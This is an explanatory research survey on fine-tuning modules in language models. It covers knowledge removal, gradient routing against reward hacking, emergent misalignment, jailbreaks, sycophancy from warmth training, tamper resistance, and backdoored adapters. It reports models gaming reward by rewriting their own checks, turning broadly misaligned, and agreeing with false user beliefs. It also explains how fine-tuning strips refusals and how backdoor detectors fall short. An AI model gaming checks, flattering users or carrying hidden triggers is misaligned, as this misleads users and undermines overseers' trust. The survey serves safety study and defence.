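Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models using WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Random guessing would score 25% on average. They then fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with life-science material excluded, to see whether the knowledge came back.

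| Version of the model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Deleted and cleaned up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, which were then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned after deletion and clean-up | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
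| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

Qwen scored 32.4% after REX, and fine-tuning raised this to 42.8%. Jin and colleagues also tested nine unlearning methods on Qwen. Of those that didn't ruin its general abilities, RMU gave the lowest score, 44.1%, which fine-tuning raised to 78.3%. Reattaching the new experts to the cleaned-up Qwen model, before any fine-tuning, raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. A developer can therefore keep a full version for approved users and release the version without these experts.

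Deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts from each layer of Intern-S2 left its score almost unchanged, at 78.9%. The large drop therefore came from deleting the experts that REX had trained, rather than from making the model smaller.

### Who does the fine-tuning?

The 42.8% figure applies when a developer fine-tunes the model with the new experts attached and deletes them just before release. During fine-tuning, the router can still send biology-related tokens to those experts, so they take up many of the updates that would otherwise restore the knowledge elsewhere in the model. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen after the deletion and clean-up, it reached 63.0%.

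That is almost exactly the 62.9% it scored before the clean-up. Intern-S2 also returned to within a point of its earlier score, though Gemma stayed well below. This suggests that, in the first two models, fine-tuning mostly undid the effect of RMU but not that of deleting the experts. The lasting reduction was about 20 points, much less than the initial drop of 51 points but still a better result than RMU alone.

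Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen worked better. The score on a similar test fell from 57.6% to 28.2%. The score was 27.3% after fine-tuning with the experts attached and 35.9% after fine-tuning without them.

The fine-tuning data left out the life sciences, so the biology results measure accidental recovery. An attacker would deliberately train on biology, as in the SGTM and GRAM relearning tests, and would probably recover more.

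Roland and colleagues tested GRAM only after pretraining, so nobody knows whether its modules stay separate through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. If those later stages update the core while the virology module is on, some virology could move into the core unless developers continue to route the updates. The REX results are a hint that this could happen, because the score without the new experts rose during fine-tuning on all three models, by 25 points on Intern-S2, even though the new experts were there to take up the updates.

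### Routing updates during reinforcement learning

Gradient routing can also be used after pretraining. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. They gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles and had it return a solution and the code to check that solution. The model could cheat by rewriting the check so that it always passed, or by removing the rule that each number may appear only once. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

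When they lowered the reward for flagged answers, the model stopped rewriting the whole check but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. Their own method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and adds two adapters to the frozen model. Ordinary answers update both adapters, while flagged answers update only the one the developer will later delete. The model therefore earns no extra reward by switching to cheating that the monitor misses. They also trained the other adapter alone on programming problems with no opportunity to cheat.

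Before Ward and colleagues deleted one of its two adapters, the model cheated in up to 38% of its answers by rewriting the check. After the deletion, it hardly cheated. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model. When they instead trained both adapters on every answer and deleted the same one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing was needed to remove nearly all the cheating.

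In this experiment the monitor missed one kind of cheating entirely, which is closer to a real classifier's errors than removing labels at random. But the model never learned to cheat that way much during training with GRAFT, so the result doesn't show that deletion would have removed the behaviour. Tests with a much smaller model in six simple settings are more informative. Routing the kinds of cheating that the monitor could detect also suppressed the kinds it couldn't, although Ward and colleagues also penalised flagged answers when they trained the kept adapter alone.

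### Capabilities that overlap

Better labels and routing can't fully separate two capabilities that depend on the same knowledge. As Cloud and colleagues point out, general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Filtering out only texts about weapons might leave enough for a model to work out the rest, while filtering out everything relevant would make the model useless for biology. They argue that routing could allow a better compromise, but not that it avoids the problem.

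The losses in REX were mainly in subjects related to the one removed. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU, the general exam, but accounted for 57 to 75% of the drop in its score after biology removal. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on those ten subjects after REX and 85.8% after the same RMU clean-up without the deletion. On all other subjects, the scores were 83.2% and 84.2%. A medical student using the public version would notice a much larger loss than the average score suggests.

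A module's boundary therefore has to depend on what users need as well as what is dangerous. A narrow virology module would leave more medical knowledge in the public version, but also more of the background that helps someone understand dangerous methods. Someone could also put the missing details in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is, because the rest of the model can still use what the user supplies.

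## What unintended changes can a narrow update cause?

Removing a module can damage a model's knowledge of related subjects, while training one can also affect its answers on unrelated subjects. These effects are easy to miss because a developer who trains an adapter on programming examples, for instance, has little reason to check whether the model's answers about dictators have changed.

### Emergent misalignment

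In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on narrow, harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly.

Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code's implied purpose mattered as well as the code itself.

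In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models, using the insecure code from the original study and, as a control, the matching secure code. They trained all the weights of the GPT models and rank-32 LoRA adapters for the Qwen models. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the answers to the eight questions, from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

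| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code lowered the two Qwen scores by 11 and 5 points, so part of their decline came from fine-tuning on code of either kind. Insecure code lowered them by 21 and 30 points more than secure code did. None of the four models had a detectable drop in MMLU accuracy, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the change.

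Fine-tuning on bad advice can have a similar effect. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. Questions about safety and harm produced the most misaligned answers, but everyday questions about dealing with other people also produced some.

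### A rank-1 adapter is enough

A small update can cause emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turner and colleagues produced it in 2025 with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. Such an adapter trains one number for every 2,560 weights in a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect by training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose sharply both with a rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

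*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared updates of different ranks when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure-code data. The share of misaligned answers fell as rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64.

That trend comes from one training run per rank, and rank may not be the only cause, because the rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 adapters. On models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the rate stayed at about 2% or lower at every rank.

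Full fine-tuning on the same code produced misaligned answers 0.3% of the time over four runs, compared with 3.4% for rank-32 LoRA. But this advantage depended on the model and the data. Full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned the GPT models in the first table. With bad medical advice as training data, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 22% of the time after full fine-tuning and 25% after LoRA. With good medical advice, it gave misaligned answers at most 1% of the time with either method.

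A rank-1 update moves a matrix's output along the same vector for almost every input, which makes it less surprising that changing so few numbers has such a broad effect. If that vector pushes the model towards a general attitude, it can do so in conversations on any subject.

### Why the lesson spreads

Nadaf looked for such an attitude in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model before any harmful training. The model read the same text after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and again after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference between the hidden states reflected the kind of speaker. Nadaf did this separately for four subjects and found the main directions of difference in each. These sets of directions overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random sets of the same size.

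Adding the shared directions to the original model's hidden states caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. The model therefore already had a general representation of a reckless speaker, and training on one subject could strengthen it.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter uses this representation as a shortcut. The adapter doesn't have enough capacity to learn the security flaws in detail, but shifting the model towards a malicious speaker makes flawed code somewhat more likely. A larger update can learn the flaws themselves. Bad medical advice is already close to the reckless speaker's behaviour, so even full fine-tuning spreads that behaviour to other topics. This account fits their results on Qwen, but their direct measure of closeness barely distinguished the medical data from the code.

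Costa and Vicente argue that, besides the shift in speaker, the model becomes worse at playing different characters. They had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire as 100 different people. It chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. This could matter to a service that relies on one model to adapt to many kinds of user.

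### Can developers prevent or reverse it?

Inoculation prompting is one remedy that follows from the experiment with the security course. It adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. Drake and Eberstadt described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, and two repeat runs also produced none. The model also wrote insecure code less often, in about 10% of its coherent programs instead of 28%. This reduction is useful when the flaws are an accident in the data, but it would undermine the training if the developer wanted to teach that behaviour.

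The educational framing may not help every model. In Nadaf's own runs, training on the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the educational version.

Developers can also try to reverse the damage by training on good answers, but a quick recovery can depend on the length of those answers. Rao and colleagues found that 40 examples of sound financial advice sharply reduced the misalignment, and that the model then resisted further training on bad advice. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. A developer who relies on a quick repair should therefore check that the model hasn't just learned to write longer answers.

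### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if the data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for a 1-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on two general instruction collections, Dolly and Alpaca, with all safety-related questions removed. They then measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially for both models after training on either dataset.

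To test whether the training process itself was responsible, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human answers with ones generated by the Llama model. Training the model on its own answers caused much less harm, and with Dolly it even improved safety after the first pass through the data. So the use of LoRA and the weight changes themselves can't explain most of the loss. Unfamiliar answers seem to be the main cause, as they were for forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. But training a model on its own answers is better suited to changing format or emphasis than to adding new knowledge.

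The training objective may matter too. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives, all with LoRA adapters on the same models and data:

- ordinary supervised fine-tuning
- inoculation prompting
- DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers
- conditional fine-tuning, which marks training examples as safe or unsafe
- ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with pairs of better and worse answers
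- KL-regularised fine-tuning, which penalises drift from the original model's output

They then tried five jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over several amounts of training data.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
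| Inoculation | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the objective matters little for short training runs but a great deal for longer ones, and that ORPO and the KL penalty protect the model best. The averages only partly support this. Outside mathematics, the objectives differ by less than two points, which is within measurement uncertainty. In mathematics, ORPO does best but the KL penalty does worst.

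In the longest mathematics runs, 8.7% of attacks succeeded after ORPO and 9.3% after inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the test problems, while the inoculated model solved 73.5%. ORPO may therefore have been safer partly because it changed the model less. Unlike inoculation, though, ORPO's longer runs caused no significant rise in the model's agreement with statements that express manipulative or callous traits.

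The ORPO results also suggest that mixing safety examples into the training data, a common precaution, may not be enough if the objective uses them poorly. The worse answers in ORPO's pairs included unsafe ones, which showed the model directly what to avoid. DPO used the same kind of pairs and did no better than supervised fine-tuning in mathematics.

### Training a model to be warm

Personalisation often means changing a model's tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this affects factual accuracy in five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They rewrote the model's replies in real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, then used the results for supervised fine-tuning.

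The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals on all four test sets. Their error rate was higher by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. When users stated a mistaken belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. For example, a warm model might comfort a sad user who believed the Earth was flat and then agree that it is.

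Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm and cold replies may still have differed in ways other than warmth.

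Standard tests mostly did not detect the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals in general knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop on MMLU for Llama-8B, and refused harmful requests at similar rates.

Smaller models may be more vulnerable. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters for four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Training on text rewritten to sound warm made two of the four more likely to comply with harmful instructions. Some existing datasets of empathetic conversations increased compliance more. Training on 1,431 examples from one of them raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance from 40% to 75%.

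Cheung and Yang reduced the problem by rewriting the conversations so that the users' messages were blunt and sceptical and the replies were warm but calming. This gave the model examples of warmth without agreement. Compliance with harmful instructions fell below the original level in all four models, and their answers became warmer, though their MMLU scores fell slightly. Rewriting only the users' messages recovered much of the safety but lost the warmth. These tests covered harmful requests rather than users' mistaken beliefs, so they don't show whether the same data would prevent the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

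### Personal information in the prompt

Personalisation can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five models access to memories of ordinary conversations and retrieved three memories for each request. The models complied with harmful requests more often with all five memory systems tested. The smallest increase in compliance was on GPT-4o-mini, from 23.1% to 26.8%, and the largest was on DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9.0% to 30.9%.

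Harmless memories about a user could make a dangerous request look innocent. For instance, a model that knew a user liked hiking might treat a question about starting a fire as one about campfires. The effect was greatest when the memories and the request were about the same subject. Guo and colleagues report that having the model check for this mistake before answering reduces the problem.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) put short descriptions of invented users in the prompts of nine models, again without changing any weights. On factual questions, this caused no systematic rise in sycophancy. The models did give in when a user challenged them, but the descriptions made little difference to this.

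The effects on other questions depended on the situation. When giving personal advice, most of the models became more comforting but also more willing to question how the user saw the problem. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. The study tested longer arguments on one Qwen model. A description of the user alone had no significant effect there, but the model abandoned its position more often when the user's objections drew on personal experience.

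These results are compatible with the warmth study, because a user description gives the model information it may or may not use, while warmth training changes how it answers everyone. None of these experiments trained an adapter on one person's records, so they don't show whether a private adapter would have either effect.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector can control such traits more directly. It is the average hidden state when a model shows a trait, minus the average when it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can build one from a plain description of the trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor a model, or subtract it from the hidden states while the model runs.

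They can also use it during fine-tuning, in a method called preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a value of 1.0 along the sycophancy direction, and the model starts at 0. If the trainer adds 0.8 throughout training, the weights need to supply only the remaining 0.2. When the trainer removes the vector, the model is left at 0.2 instead of 1.0.

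*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data designed to teach sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait scores to 89–100%. The table shows the scores at the strongest steering. It also shows how often attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, succeeded with and without that steering.

| Model and trait | Trait score with steering | Attack success without → with steering |
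|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering only partly suppressed the traits, and the hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. The change in refusals was mostly an improvement, perhaps because steering counteracted damage from the hallucination data. But the developer hadn't asked for it, and MMLU scores didn't reflect it. Each result comes from a single run.

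### Limiting the direction of the update

Instead of adding a vector, a trainer can remove the harmful direction from the hidden states throughout training, so that using it does not lower the training loss. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training on the insecure code, the model still learned to write insecure code, but 2.0% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction.

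Nadaf removed a larger set of directions and reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Filtering the same directions out of the weight updates barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with filtering and 26.7% without. Many different weight changes can produce the same hidden states, so training may easily reach those states even when the update is restricted.

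Subtracting the direction during training can make a model more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% on a 7-billion-weight model and from 19% to 28% on the 32-billion-weight one. They take this as a warning against removing the direction when the data is openly harmful. However, the experiment doesn't show that removal would also backfire, because subtracting a vector is different from removing a direction. In the sycophancy example, subtracting 0.8 would force the weights to learn 1.8, and the model would end up with more of the trait once the subtraction stopped.

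### Testing after each update

No single test detects all of these changes. Rao and colleagues found little sign of emergent misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, because the problem mostly appears in answers to innocent questions. Safety tests can also give conflicting results. After sycophancy steering on Qwen2.5-14B, Tang and colleagues found that the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement, while compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%.

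A developer therefore needs to test the updated model on innocent open questions, harmful requests and questions that include a user's mistaken belief, and compare its answers with those the model gave before the update. Testing one training run may not be enough. Fraser and colleagues trained the small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed, and its compliance with unsafe requests after four passes ranged from 73% to 82%.

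Rare misbehaviour also takes many samples to find. If 1% of a model's answers are misaligned, a test of 300 independent answers has about a 5% chance of finding none. Testing a million private adapters this way would mean generating and grading 300 million answers, and repeating the work after every update. Testing the shared parts thoroughly and only a sample of the private adapters would be more practical, but it could easily miss the one user whose records are full of bad advice.

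## How could fine-grained control be misused, and what limits it?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training by accident, so people can also weaken it on purpose. The limits on this misuse depend mostly on who holds the weights. The provider of a hosted model does the training on examples the customer uploads, keeps the fine-tuned model and can refuse to run it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it without the original developer seeing the data or the new model.

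Modules also create risks for the people who use them. A downloaded adapter may contain hidden behaviour, an adapter trained on someone's records may reveal those records, and a model fitted to one person may become better at influencing that person.

### Checks by hosted services

Microsoft checks fine-tuning jobs twice. It first scans the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a similar test of each finished model in 13 categories, such as threats, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model.

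These checks can miss a deliberate attack. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the training data may look innocuous and the finished model may misbehave only in situations the attacker knows about. A hosted service can still filter requests and answers while the model runs, but someone running an open-weight model can remove the filter.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Only organisations that have recently used a fine-tuned model can still create new jobs, and they will lose that access on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until their base models shut down, which for GPT-4.1 happens on 14 January. A provider that hosts a model can thus retire every fine-tuned version of it at once, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

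### Keeping updates away from safety behaviour

A provider that runs the training can also restrict the update. Suppose that requests the model should refuse produce hidden states along a few perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of Q. The trainer can replace an update ΔW with

ΔW_safe = ΔW(I − QQᵀ)

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. If an input q lies entirely along the protected directions, QQᵀq = q, so ΔW_safe q = 0 and the update has no effect on it. With two-number inputs and the first direction protected, an update row of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). AlphaEdit protects facts in much the same way.

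The guarantee covers only the directions in Q, and a request in unfamiliar wording may produce a hidden state outside them. In Nadaf's experiments, filtering directions out of the weight updates barely reduced emergent misalignment. The method is therefore better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping attackers, who can train an open-weights model without it.

### Tamper-resistant training

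An open-weight model has to carry its protection in the weights themselves. One defence, TAR, simulates attacks during training. In simplified form, the trainer minimises

L_keep(θ) + λL_safe(A(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_keep is low if the model keeps its general abilities, L_safe is low if it still refuses harmful requests after the attack, and λ balances the two. The defence may not hold against a real attacker who trains differently from the simulation.

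*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. It searched over training settings for each attack and counted only attacked models that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Attacks could make every model comply with harmful requests, with scores of at least 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The TAR defence lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

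Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong version of the attack, no setting kept the score below 0.82. Such defences might therefore help a hosted service whose customers upload a few harmful examples by mistake.

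Developers have often reported that these defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps. But according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the most any defence resisted in other researchers' tests was several hundred steps.

### Making removed knowledge costly to restore

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, while data filtering tries to keep it out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that its filtered models appeared to resist more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering of a 6.9-billion-weight language model would cost less than $100 in computing. This estimate assumes the attacker has suitable data and the skill to use it.

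Their own experiments used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting them, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored their performance. Fine-tuning cost more for larger models, up to about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion weights.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added gradient ascent to filtering, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the training text, then used some of them to make medical text less probable, taking one gradient ascent step after every 50 ordinary steps. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

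| Model size (weights) | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression raised the requirement 20-fold with almost no loss on general text. But 2.09 million tokens, roughly 20 novels, is only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining text. Matching an unfiltered model's predictions doesn't restore all its medical knowledge, though. After a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi ran these attacks themselves, and the *TamperBench* results are a good reason to wait for tests by others.

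### Adapters from strangers

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that third-party models can already be compromised. A backdoored adapter behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger chosen by its maker. Ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

Signing protects the adapter on its way from publisher to user. The publisher's software computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs that hash. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool that checks a model against its signature and the publisher's claimed identity. A valid signature shows who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but a dishonest publisher can also sign a backdoored adapter.

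A second check is whether the adapter fits the model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) requires that an adapter's declared base model match exactly and that its update not be close to zero. One public adapter failed with an update size of 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for the four that passed. In another set, two of four adapters named a different minor version of the base model. These checks catch mistakes, but a competent attacker would pass both.

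Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for backdoors without running the model. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they compute five statistics of the LoRA update. One is the share of the total strength in the strongest direction:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

An update with strengths 8, 1 and 1 scores 0.8, while one with strengths 4, 3 and 3 scores 0.4. A simple link between trigger and response tends to concentrate the update, and a classifier learns to recognise this concentration from the 20 statistics combined. It correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored test adapters for each of three base models.

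The detector missed none of the 50 adapters, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, and the researchers assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt to the detector.

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, check prompts instead of whole adapters. They monitor the few numbers that the adapter's matrix A produces for each token, because a trigger tends to make these numbers unusually large at only a few tokens. If M is the largest size over the prompt's tokens and ā is the average, the score at one adapted matrix is

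s = M ln(1 + M/ā)

With M fixed at 10, the score falls from 24 to 11 as the average rises from 1 to 5. The program monitors the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least on 40 clean prompts, and rejects prompts with unusually high scores. Across 75 backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.49% of prompts with triggers and accepted 96.59% of clean ones.

The false alarms matter because triggers are probably rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, the program would catch about 98 of the 100 triggers in a million prompts, but it would also reject about 34,000 prompts without one. The method needs access to the adapter's internal calculations, which a hosting company has but its customers don't.

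Scanning adapters one by one can also miss harm, because two adapters that are harmless alone can cause harm together. The two-weight example of merging showed that a combined model can contain an interaction that neither update produces alone. *PermDoRA* (2026), a study of adapters for controlling access, found that making updates perpendicular doesn't solve the interference problem. A library of 1,000 adapters has 499,500 pairs, too many to test. An operator can instead test the exact combination it plans to use and record the signed files and strengths that went into it. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) warns that without such a record, merging can obscure where the parts came from and weaken their safety and licence conditions.

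### What an adapter reveals about its owner

An adapter trained on private records can leak information about them even if nobody sees them. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular text was in the training data. Researchers often score such attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random outside text, which is 0.5 for guessing.

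*JUMP* (2026) measured this in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Its strongest attack reached 0.938 after full fine-tuning but only 0.512 to 0.675 after LoRA, and larger adapters leaked more. The LoRA models may have leaked less partly because they learned less from the texts. LoRA also doesn't guarantee privacy, since a rank-1,024 adapter in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) leaked much more, with an AUC of 0.850 under a different attack.

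Differential privacy does give a guarantee. A training procedure T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Leaving δ aside, ε = 0.01 means that one record can change the probability of any result by at most about 1%. At ε = 10, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which guarantees very little. For LoRA, the trainer usually gets this protection in three steps:

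1. Compute a separate gradient for each example, covering only A and B.
2. Shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise and update the adapter.

Shrinking limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise hides what remains. Together, they cut the attack's AUC on the rank-1,024 adapter from 0.850 to 0.497 at ε = 0.01.

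The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu et al., 2022) reports that accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.2% to 87.8% at ε = 6.7. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that Llama-2 performed noticeably worse even at ε = 10, and that training took 7 to 31 times as long. The paper judges the method impractical.

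Differential privacy is also difficult to apply to personal adapters, because its guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If a record is one email, differential privacy can hide whether that email was in the training data, but the adapter may still reveal habits that appear in hundreds of emails. If a record is everything one person wrote, a strongly private adapter would have to be almost the same for everyone, which defeats its purpose. This second definition makes more sense for shared parts, such as OPPU's task adapter. Personal adapters need access controls and encryption.

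None of this hides the records from the company that does the training. *Privacy-Preserving Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Language Model Services* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which users alter their text before uploading it. A program adds noise to each word's vector and substitutes the word whose vector is nearest to the result. At moderate settings, "I would like to eat a burger" became "It rogate calhoun to drive 25 pulitzer". Training directly on such text made the model much worse, so the method replaces only certain parts of speech, matching each word with another of the same type, and adds a second training task to recover some of the lost performance.

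### Persuasion and flattery

A model that knows someone's habits and worries might be better at changing their mind, but the evidence is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values were more persuasive than generic ones, and in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt.

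*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that training a model to persuade can make it substantially more persuasive. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a political study with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues pointed to training and prompting as important factors. So a model trained to persuade everyone may be a more immediate danger than one personalised to each user. But giving a model a few facts about someone is a weak test of what an adapter could learn from months of that person's reactions.

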